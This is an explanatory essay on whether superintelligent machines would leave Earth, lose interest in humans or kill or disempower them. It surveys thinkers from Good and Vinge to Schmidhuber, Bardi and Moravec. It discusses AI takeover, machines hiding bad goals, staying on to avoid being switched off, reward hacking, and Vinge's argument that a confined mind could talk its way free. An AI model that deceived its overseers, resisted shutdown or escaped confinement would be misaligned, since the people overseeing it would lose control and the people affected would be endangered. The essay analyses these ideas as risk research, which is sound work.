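# Would superintelligent machines leave humanity behind or exterminate it? The scenarios and the arguments for each

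## What are the scenarios, and what do they assume?

A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven technological growth escapes human control and prediction. Writers on these subjects have described several possible outcomes for humanity. In some accounts, the machines leave for space. In others, they stay but lose interest in people. Some accounts have humans dying, either because the machines treat them as a danger or because the machines use up something humans need to live. In others, humans survive but no longer decide anything important.

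### Good and Vinge on human survival

The usual starting point is an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most writers date it to 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good meant a machine that outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

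An ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, more or less by definition. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to bring the next one within reach. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, the process slows down.

In a lecture at IBM six years earlier, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) gave the alternatives as a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award. Good now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep anyone from preventing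 a machine takeover, and he compared people to lemmings.

The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" in human history by the 1950s, but Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, largely gave the word its present sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

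Vinge thought the human era could end without humans dying out. "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility," he wrote, but he suggested that it might not be the scariest one. He asked readers to think of the ways people relate to animals. In his account, a world run by far greater minds would still use minds of roughly human ability as components of larger systems, and some of these might only process signals. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly different text of the same essay, also describes a hopeful version in which humans become their own successors and those who remain unaltered receive "benign treatment."

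### Why a machine's goals matter

These warnings included little explanation of why a superintelligence would harm anyone. Later writers tried to explain this by thinking about goals, and four terms from that discussion recur in nearly every argument about human survival.

The first is the orthogonality thesis. Its standard statement, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and the sand-counter could have that skill whether or not it was irrational or immoral in some deeper sense, a question he leaves open. He allows some exceptions.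 A very dim machine may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent machine that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. If the thesis is broadly right, we can't assume that a machine will become kind just because it becomes intelligent.

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to a further goal. The sand-counter, for example, has a reason to stay switched on because it cannot count once it is off. Bostrom argues that a few instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Another of his examples is keeping one's final goals unchanged, because a machine whose goals will change is less likely to achieve its current ones. The thesis offers a way to predict some of the behaviour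 of a mind whose final goals are unknown.

A machine is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and humans would not endorse. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person to speed up its drug trials. Simple systems already go wrong in a similar way. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head.

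Thorstad points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that sets slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but not in a way that should worry anyone. The frightening scenarios require much stronger misalignment, in which the machine either gives far too little weight to humans losing their power or values some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighs that loss.

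Takeover means misaligned machines gaining effectively all power over events on Earth. A system might behave cooperatively until nobody could stop it, then seize control. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe both this sudden takeover and a gradual one, in which people hand over economic, political and social functions until they have none left. They treat extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate possible results of losing control, so humans could survive a takeover.

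### The main outcomes

The table sets out the outcomes that writers most often discuss.

| Outcome | Where are the machines? | What happens to humans? | What is the motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | In space | They remain on Earth, and live if the machines leave the Earth and its sunlight usable | The machines can pursue their goals better elsewhere |
| Loss of interest | On Earth or in space | They carry on, unless the machines' activities happen to harm them | None that concerns humans |
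| Pre-emptive killing | On Earth, at least at the time | The machines kill them on purpose | To stop humans from retaliating, switching the machines off or building a rival |
| By-product extinction | On Earth, or close enough to affect it | They die because the machines use or alter what humans need to live | Some other goal, to which human death is a side effect |
| Survival without power | Usually on Earth, and in charge of it | They live, but control nothing of importance | Some use for humans, or some concern for them |

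Whether machines leave the Earth doesn't determine whether they harm humanity. They could destroy the planet as they leave, for instance by taking it apart for materials. They could also build a Dyson swarm, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures most or all of its light. If the swarm left no light for the Earth, the planet would freeze even with no machines on it. A superintelligence could also stay on Earth without doing harm, for example if its only goal were to prevent anyone from building a second one and it otherwise let people get on with their lives.

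A machine's motive also does not determine what happens to humans. A machine with no preference about whether humans live or die would leave them alone if they were not in its way and kill them if they were, so indifference can lead to either loss of interest or by-product extinction. Extinction can also come from a machine that fears humans. The difference in motive matters for prevention, because a credible human promise never to switch the machines off might remove the reason for pre-emptive killing but would do nothing about a machine that needs the land.

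The physicist Max Tegmark had earlier set out a wider range of scenarios in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises all twelve for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from AI. Several fall outside the table because humans and machines live together on good terms, humans keep the superintelligence under control, or nobody builds one (in one case a surveillance state forbids the research, and in another humanity destroys itself first). The harmless machine that only blocks rivals is Tegmark's "Gatekeeper". His "Zookeeper" is an unpleasant form of survival without power, in which the machine keeps some humans alive who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In "Descendants", machines replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs. Some writers have recommended this outcome.

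Of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, "Conquerors" is the closest to the extinction scenarios. In Conn's summary, the AI gets rid of humans because it decides that they are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. Answering one of these reasons doesn't answer the others, since humans too weak to threaten anything would still be using matter that the AI could use. None of Conn's twelve summaries describes the machines leaving the Earth.

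### What the scenarios take for granted

Every scenario in the table assumes that machines become far more capable than people, act on goals, and escape human control. Some researchers reject one or more of these assumptions.

Vinge took doubts about machine capability seriously. He cited the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued against the idea that machine minds were practical. He also reported a minority view that single neurons do far more computing than most people supposed, which meant the hardware of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If so, he wrote, progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

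That doubt is harder to hold now. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the early stages of Good's feedback loop may already be visible, because AI coding agents have taken on a crucial part of building AI. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, and they note that many people now expect it much sooner. But outperforming humans on nearly all tasks is a lower bar than superintelligence, which they describe as perhaps as far above humans as humans are above frogs. They also grant that the speed of any change is very uncertain, since even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes much. Amadori and colleagues find a camp of experts who expect AI to take over a large share of human work without ending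 human civilisation or even the economy.

Philosophers have objected most to the assumption about goals. Thorstad notes that many of the arguments treat artificial agents as if they had goals and optimised for them, and it may not be obvious that they do. His main objection is that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. An argument from instrumental goals to catastrophe has to show that many kinds of machine would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he thinks the leading arguments do not show this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that no one yet has a satisfactory general proof, or even a satisfactory general formalisation, of the claim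 that power is an instrumental goal for almost any agent.

Thorstad also tried Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. This is decent evidence that current models do not read instructions as literally as the machines in the older thought experiments. It is much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do. Thorstad notes that a machine with bad goals would have an incentive to hide them, so we would expect it to give a reassuring answer too.

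*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and attacks the orthogonality thesis itself. It criticizes the best-known example in the field, in which a superintelligence given the goal of making paperclips turns the whole Earth into them, humans included. The paper calls such scenarios highly unrealistic, arguing that they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Bostrom's thesis is a little more modest, since he allows exceptions and claims only that almost any pairing of the two is possible. A critic could accept that possibility and still doubt that anyone's methods of building AI would produce a paperclip-maker. Much of the disagreement is about what those methods would produce, which the orthogonality thesis does not address.

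The engineer Eric Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming but thought that people could confine them, physically or with built-in rules, and use their results safely. Vinge argued against physical confinement with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Within some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. He also argued that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous models. The argument against rules depends on a race, and would be much weaker if the competitors could agree to hold back.

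Others expect superintelligence but deny that humans will lose control of it. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine". It holds that whoever builds the first superintelligence will be able to control it and will use it to overpower every rival. Some people who hold this view worry about which government or company will get there first. If the machine stays obedient to its owners, it will not leave Earth or kill anyone for reasons of its own.

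## Why would superintelligent machines leave the Earth?

People who expect the machines to leave usually argue from physics. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, a superintelligence will seek energy and matter whatever its final goal is, and most of both are beyond the Earth. Machines can also survive in space more easily than people can, and computing may take less energy where it is cold.

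### Energy and matter

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled as far as the Earth, a distance d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth catches only the light that falls on a disc of area πR², where R is the planet's radius. Its share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With Earth's radius R at about 6,370 km and its distance from the Sun d at about 150 million km, the fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Nearly all the remaining sunlight also misses the other planets and leaves the solar system.

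Each solar panel also collects more energy in space. According to the chemist Ugo Bardi (2026) in *The Limits to AIs*, sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun provides 1,360 watts per square metre, with no night and no weather. The best sites on the ground average about 200. The difference is a factor of about seven, but Bardi thinks the practical advantage is closer to ten or fifteen.

The case is weaker for matter. Jupiter has more than 300 times the mass of the Earth, but it consists mostly of hydrogen and helium. The Earth is the largest rocky body in the solar system, and the whole asteroid belt, a popular site for the first robot factories in these scenarios, has less than a thousandth of its mass. Material is much easier to carry away from an asteroid than from the Earth, though, because an asteroid's gravity is so much weaker. On the other hand, geological processes have concentrated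 many of the Earth's useful metals into ores, and Bardi thinks machines living in space might find some of them worth fetching.

Machines also don't need what the Earth provides for living things. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *The Age of Robots* (1993), called the sunlit vacuum of space "as benign for mechanics, electronics and optics as it is lethal" for organic life. A robot doesn't breathe, and weightlessness doesn't disorient it. On the Earth, oxygen and water corrode its parts, and gravity limits the size of what it can build.

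Space has drawbacks for machines too. High-energy radiation damages electronics, and there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a computer has to radiate all its waste heat. Bardi treats both as engineering problems that shielding, spare parts and careful design can solve. That seems reasonable for a superintelligence, since human engineers already run computers on spacecraft.

### The argument from cold

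The other physical argument concerns the energy that computers use. A computer sometimes has to erase information, for instance when it corrects errors, and erasing requires a minimum amount of energy. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has k ln 2 more entropy than a cell reset to 0, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, this entropy can't vanish, so the computer has to move it into its surroundings. Surroundings at temperature T must absorb heat TS to gain entropy S. Erasing one bit therefore takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, a limit known as Landauer's principle.

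At 300 K, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. At 3 K, close to the temperature of the universe's background radiation, the limit is a hundred times higher, at 3.5 × 10²² bits per joule. To benefit from this, a computer needs surroundings that are already cold, because even a perfect refrigerator on the Earth would use as much energy as the colder computer saved.

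Ćirković and Bradbury (2006) used this formula in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* to predict where advanced civilisations would live. They wanted to explain why SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, had found nothing. Starlight supplies most of the heat that reaches a solid object in interstellar space, and it weakens towards the edge of the Galaxy. In the outermost regions, where nearly all the stars lie closer to the centre, starlight falls off with the square of the distance from the centre. An object gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so its temperature falls with the square root of that distance. Moving four times as far out halves the temperature and doubles the number of bits that each joule can erase.

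Ćirković and Bradbury concluded that civilisations would move their computers outward until matter became too thin to supply them, so most would end up in a ring around the rim of the Milky Way. They would also find fewer supernovae there, and more hydrogen and helium that stars had not yet turned into heavier elements. Some gas clouds closer in are as cold as 10 K, but they last only about a million years, and new stars form inside them.

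Ćirković and Bradbury admit that their most controversial assumption is that advanced civilisations, however different, will all try to process information as efficiently as possible. They defend it by arguing that a civilisation will want as much computing as it can get whether it devotes itself to pleasure or to achievement.

The account is about aliens, but it also covers younger civilisations like ours. An old civilisation would have little need to talk to minds trillions of times weaker than its own. It might still prefer to let them develop independently, because they could happen upon a useful design that it had missed. In this scenario, humans survive because they are far away and have slight research value.

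The calculation leaves out speed. A square metre of surface at 300 K radiates about 460 watts, while the same surface at 3 K radiates less than five millionths of a watt. The colder computer erases a hundred times as many bits per joule, but it can shed only a hundred-millionth as much heat each second. With the same surface area, it therefore erases about a millionth as many bits per second, which would suit only a machine that could wait much longer for its results.

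Moving away from the Sun to reach colder places also means getting less sunlight. Neptune is thirty times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so each square metre there receives a nine-hundredth of the light, but the temperature of an object in that light is only about five and a half times lower. A solar-powered machine that moved there to save energy would lose far more than it saved. To benefit from the cold, it would need to bring or find fuel.

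A more basic objection comes from a dispute over whether civilisations should wait for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argued that a civilisation could do up to 10³⁰ times more computing if it saved its energy until the distant future, when the background radiation will be far colder. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that this assumes a computer must dump its entropy into the background radiation, when it can use any system that has not yet reached equilibrium. For example, two objects at different temperatures can drive an engine that erases bits until the temperatures are equal. This lack of equilibrium, which physicists call negentropy, is the resource that runs out, and one bit of it erases one bit of error at any background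 temperature.

Bennett and colleagues' reply to an argument for waiting also weakens the argument for moving. The solar system is full of matter that is out of equilibrium, and a machine could use it up where it is. A machine could also stay cold near the Sun. A sunshield keeps the James Webb Space Telescope below 50 K at about the Earth's distance from the Sun. Bennett and colleagues add that a civilisation has an incentive to take control of as much of the universe as it can, including the parts that look inert. This is more worrying for anyone living in those parts than a migration to the edge of the Galaxy would be.

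The cold gives machines a weak reason to leave, and the sunlight gives them a much stronger one. Neither reason determines what would happen to the people who remain. A common argument is that machines able to use the rest of the solar system would also use the Earth and all of the Sun's light. Writers who predict departure have offered different reasons why humans might be safe.

### Tipler's doomed Earth

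In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler notes that the Sun will one day engulf the Earth. He argues that AIs will be the ones to colonise space, along with "human downloads" (human minds running on computers), because AIs are suited to life beyond the Earth and humans and other animals are not. He expects them to settle the Moon and Mars before people do, or perhaps to take the planets apart.

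Tipler gives two reasons not to fear superintelligent machines. Science depends on the peaceful exchange of ideas, so machines able to survive in space would need a non-violent, scientific outlook. They would also have nothing to fight humans over, because humans need only a thin shell of air around one small planet, while the machines would have the whole universe. They would leave the Earth "and never look back", much as humans left the East African Rift Valley.

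In this scenario, humans live on undisturbed until the Sun is close to destroying the Earth. Biological humans then die out, and anyone who still wants to live must become a download. The biosphere goes into computers too.

The Sun will not swallow the Earth for several billion years, so its death gives a machine no reason to leave this century. An early departure would have to be for resources, and Tipler must then explain why machines that might dismantle Mars would spare the Earth. The Rift Valley comparison doesn't explain this, because humans spread out of East Africa without abandoning it, and millions of people live along the Rift today. A growing population usually keeps its old territory when it adds new territory.

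### Schmidhuber's curious machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a computer scientist whose laboratories developed long short-term memory, a type of neural network widely used in speech recognition and translation. He argues that superintelligent machines would leave Earth for resources. In *Falling Walls* (2017), an essay for Scientific American, he points out that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and that space is friendly to suitable robots. He expects self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt and then a transformed solar system. The machines would fill the Galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, travelling as radio signals between transmitters and receivers that slower craft had already installed. *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, an article in Futurism, reports a talk in which he predicted trillions of these factories in the belt by 2050 but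 said that filling the Galaxy would take a few million years.

Schmidhuber expects superintelligent machines to leave the Earth by their own choice, to go where the matter and energy are. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that AIs that aren't free to set their own goals will never become as smart as those that are, so the free ones will be the ones that matter in the long run.

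Schmidhuber's reasons for thinking humans safe come from his work on what he calls artificial curiosity. A curious program looks for experiments that will teach it something new. Life and civilisation would at first give such a program much to learn, so Schmidhuber expects the machines to be very interested in humans and in their own origins. But the program gains nothing more from a subject once it has learned everything about it. On an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said that the AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it and would then find others of their own kind the best source of new information.

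After that, he relies on the machines' indifference to keep humans safe. He told the consulting firm BCG, in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that most beings are mainly interested in those similar to themselves, because those are the ones they can cooperate or compete with. Politicians pay attention to other politicians, and frogs to other frogs. People are much smarter than ants but don't try to kill them all, and ants still far outnumber people. In an interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that you should be afraid of someone when you share goals and have to fight over them.

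In Schmidhuber's scenario, humans survive at first because the machines are curious about them, and later because the machines are far away and busy with each other.

The ant comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Ants survive as a group because they are tiny and numerous and can live in the gaps that people leave, but builders often destroy individual nests without any wish to harm ants. Humans are a single species of large animal that needs farmland and breathable air, so they would have fewer such gaps. When The Hindu asked Schmidhuber whether humans could go extinct, he said no but acknowledged that people have accidentally exterminated many species.

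Agents with different goals can still come into conflict, because they may need the same land or sunlight. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a set of emailed answers, Schmidhuber himself wrote that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", because many users will give AIs goals that partly conflict with those of humans. He expects physics and the supply of resources to determine which goals help AIs to multiply. If so, competition should favour machines that take whatever they can use, and he gives no reason there why they would leave the Earth's resources alone.

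Critics have also attacked Schmidhuber's reliance on curiosity. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the hope that AIs that care about finding simple explanations would create a future that humans would value. It suggests that Schmidhuber never asked how a machine that wanted only such explanations could get the most of them with the fewest resources. This is a guess about what he had considered, but the question is a good one, because a machine might learn more by turning a city into laboratories than by watching the people in it.

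TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a speech at a United Nations summit on AI in which Schmidhuber noted how much of the Sun's energy now escapes and added, "It's not going to stay like that." Machines that caught all of it would leave the Earth dark. They could spare the planet by giving up less than a billionth of the total, but his account doesn't explain why they would do so.

### Bardi's treeline

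Bardi, who credits Anthropic's chatbot Claude as a co-author of his essay, begins with competition. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* in one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Biologists call this competitive exclusion, the rule that two species can't live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. Bardi thinks the rule applies to AIs even if they have no desires, because developers copy the models that do well and discard the others. AIs would compete with people for land, which people use to grow food and AIs would use for solar panels. In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole planet and nothing biological would survive.

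Species can escape this rule by living in different places. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but grass can grow at altitudes where trees can't. Bardi predicts a similar "treeline" between AIs and humans. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and badly in rainforests, under monsoon cloud and at latitudes above about 60 degrees. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land suits people reasonably well but is poor for solar panels. The best sunlight is in orbit, so most of the AIs would end up there.

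Humans survive in this scenario, but in smaller numbers. They live in the temperate and polar regions, recycle the ruins of the earlier civilisation, and never expand into space. The AIs keep some land near the equator and mine most of what remains in the ground. People might trade with the AIs, which could find living cells a better source of some organic compounds and so have a reason to keep the climate stable. Bardi also hopes that superior minds will be merciful, though he labels that part of the essay highly speculative.

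People are protected mainly because their land is second-rate for machines. Bardi accepts that AIs could still cover it with solar panels and get less power from it. He doubts that they would, because the minerals for panels and computers are limited and would go to the sunniest sites first. But panels need mainly silicon and aluminium, which are among the most common elements in the Earth's crust, so the shortage would have to be in rarer materials. AIs also start out on the Earth, so humans would have to survive the competition for land until enough of the machines had left.

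### Moravec's pensioners and wildlife

Moravec's scenario gives humans the most elaborate protection of all. He developed it in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in shorter pieces between them. In *The Age of Robots*, machines gradually take over all work, voters tax the fully automated companies, and everyone lives on the proceeds. Moravec thinks of this as a pension whose retirement age eventually falls to birth. A review of *Robot* in The Futurist (1999) reports that he also compares humans to animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

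The pensioners rely on law, and robots can't vote. People build corporate law into the basic motivation of every robot company, so that the companies have no desire to cheat. Law-abiding companies must act together against any that goes wrong, and antitrust rules break up those that grow too large. Humans may turn themselves into something much more powerful, but those who do must give up their income, their vote and their right to live on the Earth.

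Companies then move into space for ordinary business reasons. Taxes on large or dangerous plants on Earth are high, and companies need huge research projects to compete for customers. A small "seed" colony can land on an asteroid and use local material to build a facility of almost any size. At first the colony sends its designs to the parent company.

The danger comes when a parent company fails and leaves its research division in space with no owner, customers or taxes. The division can then redesign itself as it likes, and its built-in laws matter less over time because no human voters are directing the changes. Moravec calls these abandoned divisions, and the humans who have left Earth, "Exes". They trade and cooperate, but any that fall behind are likely to be eaten by the others. He thought the rules for policing companies might have to expand into a planetary defence. He also expected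 the space frontier to develop faster than the Earth's tame economy, which suggests that the defenders would get weaker each year relative to the threat.

He was blunter two years later in an interview with the writer Charles Platt, published as *Superhumanism* (1995). He described an orphaned research division as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He said it would turn all the local material into machines, use all the available solar energy and spread towards the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

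Another of Moravec's essays, *Pigs in Cyberspace*, suggests why machines with so much room would come back. As they spread, less of their territory is undeveloped, and success depends more on using the matter they can already reach better. The Earth would be a large supply of such matter, close to where they started.

Moravec does not think of this as a disaster. He told Platt that the robots would be a continuation of humanity, as children are of their parents, and would be interested enough in their ancestors to re-create human civilisation in a simulation. But in his scenario the machines leave, their descendants later want the planet, and the people living on it do not survive, so what the earlier table calls departure leads to by-product extinction.

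## Why might the machines simply lose interest in humans?

Schmidhuber's machines eventually lose interest in people, but they leave the Earth to get sunlight and raw materials. A machine could also withdraw because it was absorbed in thinking about other things. It might stay in the building where people made it but stop answering them, because nothing they could ask or tell it mattered to it any more. Humans would then keep the Earth, as long as the machine's new activity didn't use anything they needed.

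### Golem XIV and Her

The Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem explored this idea in *Golem XIV* (1981), a book of invented documents about a supercomputer. The Pentagon builds Golem to help fight wars. As Golem grows more intelligent, it loses interest in the work because it finds the military's requirements logically inconsistent. It lectures to humans instead, and for a while it holds back its development so that they can still understand it.

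In the first lecture, on humanity's place in evolution, Golem treats living things as the means by which the genetic code copies itself, the reverse of the usual view, and human reason as a by-product. In a later lecture, Golem describes intelligence as a series of levels with gaps between them. A mind that crosses a gap has to rebuild itself so completely that it can no longer talk to the minds below. Honest Annie, another of the Pentagon's computers, is already far beyond Golem. Golem then stops communicating too, and the people who worked with it never find out why.

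Lem's Golem refuses military work because it concludes that the work makes no sense, and a machine could conclude that and still find humans fascinating. It falls silent for a different reason. The lectures suggest that it can't keep growing and remain intelligible. Lem said that the only trait Golem shared with people was curiosity, and a purely curious mind has a reason to end a conversation that is holding it back.

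In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), the machines leave affectionately. Theodore, a lonely man in Los Angeles, falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. He learns that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time and loves hundreds of them. She and the other systems upgrade themselves so that they no longer need matter to think, and then they all leave. Samantha compares her life with Theodore to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words seem endless. She still loves him, but she leaves because of this difference in speed.

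Humans survive both stories. In *Her*, this is largely because the machines upgrade themselves to run without matter, so they have nothing to compete with humans for. No known physics allows a mind to run without matter. Golem still runs on hardware and electricity, so it would have some reason to care about the people who control its power supply.

A story can show that we can imagine a mind acting on a motive without contradiction, but not that the motive is likely, because the author chooses what the machine cares about. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine as intelligent as Golem could just as well care about winning wars.

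### The transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart thinks that advanced civilisations nearly always withdraw, a view he set out in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). His argument starts from developmental biology. Identical twins differ in many small ways, but a few reliable processes bring both to much the same adult form. Smart suggests that the universe also has a few such processes, and that one of them leads all sufficiently advanced civilisations into "inner space", where they compute at ever smaller, denser and more efficient scales until they end in something like a black hole.

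Density helps a computer because parts that are closer together can exchange results sooner. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers only about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A black hole is an extreme case of density. To turn the Earth into one, you would have to squeeze it into a ball less than two centimetres across.

Smart also thinks black holes would be useful for travelling forward in time. A clock held at a distance r from the centre of a non-rotating black hole of radius R ticks at √(1 − R/r) times the rate of a clock far away. At 1 percent beyond the edge, that factor is about 0.1, so ten years pass in the wider universe for each year on the clock. A civilisation there would experience only a tenth of the enormous wait to meet others, and Smart expects civilisations to merge eventually.

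The hypothesis predicts that radio signals from each civilisation will stop once it passes through its singularity. Smart also expects astronomers to find an inner ring of the Galaxy, home to the older civilisations, where planets with signs of life are much rarer than elsewhere. This second prediction is not reassuring for anyone who hopes to be left behind in peace, because it implies that the move inward does not leave a civilisation's biosphere as it was.

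The main objection is that a civilisation can turn inward and still send machines outward. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that any civilisation in one place risks losing everything to a single disaster. Let p be the chance of such a disaster, V the value that the civilisation puts on its survival and its knowledge, and c the cost of sending backups to other stars. Sending them is worthwhile if

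pV > c

The inequality is rough, since it assumes that the backups would work, but c could be very small. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy. About nine hours of sunlight on one square kilometre at the Earth's distance from the Sun would supply that much. An advanced civilisation would send no probes only if it faced no risk, cared nothing about the long term, or got more value from using even this small amount of energy for inward computing.

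Smart's hypothesis allows for civilisations that stay in ordinary space, but treats them as "developmental failures" that should be very rare. The comparison with biology is weak. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has removed many of the lineages that did not, and we know of no such history for civilisations. Smart suggests that universes may reproduce through black holes, which could provide such a history, but nobody has observed universes reproducing.

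Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, traced the general idea to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who supposed in 1933 that older civilisations had evolved into a kind of "superreason". Ćirković considered an earlier version of Smart's hypothesis a variation on this idea, and thought this family of ideas was too vague to say confidently whether it explained the absence of aliens.

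### Waiting for a colder universe

To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season, as some animals do. According to the aestivation hypothesis of Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, advanced civilisations are asleep now, saving their energy for a colder universe. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* estimates that the background radiation will reach its final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K in roughly 1.4 trillion years. By its figures, the energy in Earth's mass alone would then power more computing than burning the entire observable universe would today.

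A mind that runs on a computer can pause itself, so a wait of a trillion years might feel like an instant. Sandberg and his co-authors add that an old civilisation would have "seen it all" and would learn little by staying awake. It would lose interest in the whole present universe, including humans.

Before they withdraw, though, these civilisations expand until they control enough raw material, and they leave machines on guard so that nobody uses it up while they sleep. The guards might, for example, stop younger civilisations from launching self-replicating probes. They would not need to put out the stars, since a star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into energy over its lifetime. Humans under such guards might keep their sunlight for a very long time but never be free to expand.

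Bennett and colleagues, who objected that a computer can exploit any lack of equilibrium without waiting, did find one situation in which waiting helps. Suppose that a civilisation has used up every temperature difference inside its territory, so that everything it owns is at the same temperature T₁, and the only remaining difference is with the background at temperature T₂. The number of bits it can still erase is proportional to

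T₁/T₂ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₂)

This comes to 6.7 if the background is ten times colder than the territory, and 94 if it is a hundred times colder. A civilisation that uses each small fall in temperature as it happens gets almost nothing, because its own stock cools along with the background. Halving the size of the steps quarters the bits gained from each one and doubles the number of steps, so the total halves.

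Bennett and colleagues conclude that sleep makes sense only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has exhausted it.

### What does the silent sky show?

These hypotheses are appealing partly because they would explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the Galaxy seems old enough for many civilisations to have spread through it, yet we see none. Ivliev's probes, at 1 percent of the speed of light, could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of its age. If we knew that many civilisations had built superintelligent machines and none had spread, we would have good evidence that such machines tend to withdraw, and we could expect ours to do the same.

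We don't know that many civilisations have built such machines. Suppose that N have, and that each machine withdraws with probability w, independently of the others. The chance that all of them withdraw, leaving the sky silent, is wᴺ. With a thousand machines and a 99 percent chance of withdrawal for each, that is about 1 in 23,000. If there were no other civilisations, the sky would be silent whatever w was. The silence is therefore evidence against a Galaxy full of expanding machines, but near-universal withdrawal and an empty Galaxy would both produce it. Choosing between those two depends on how plausible each was before we considered the silence.

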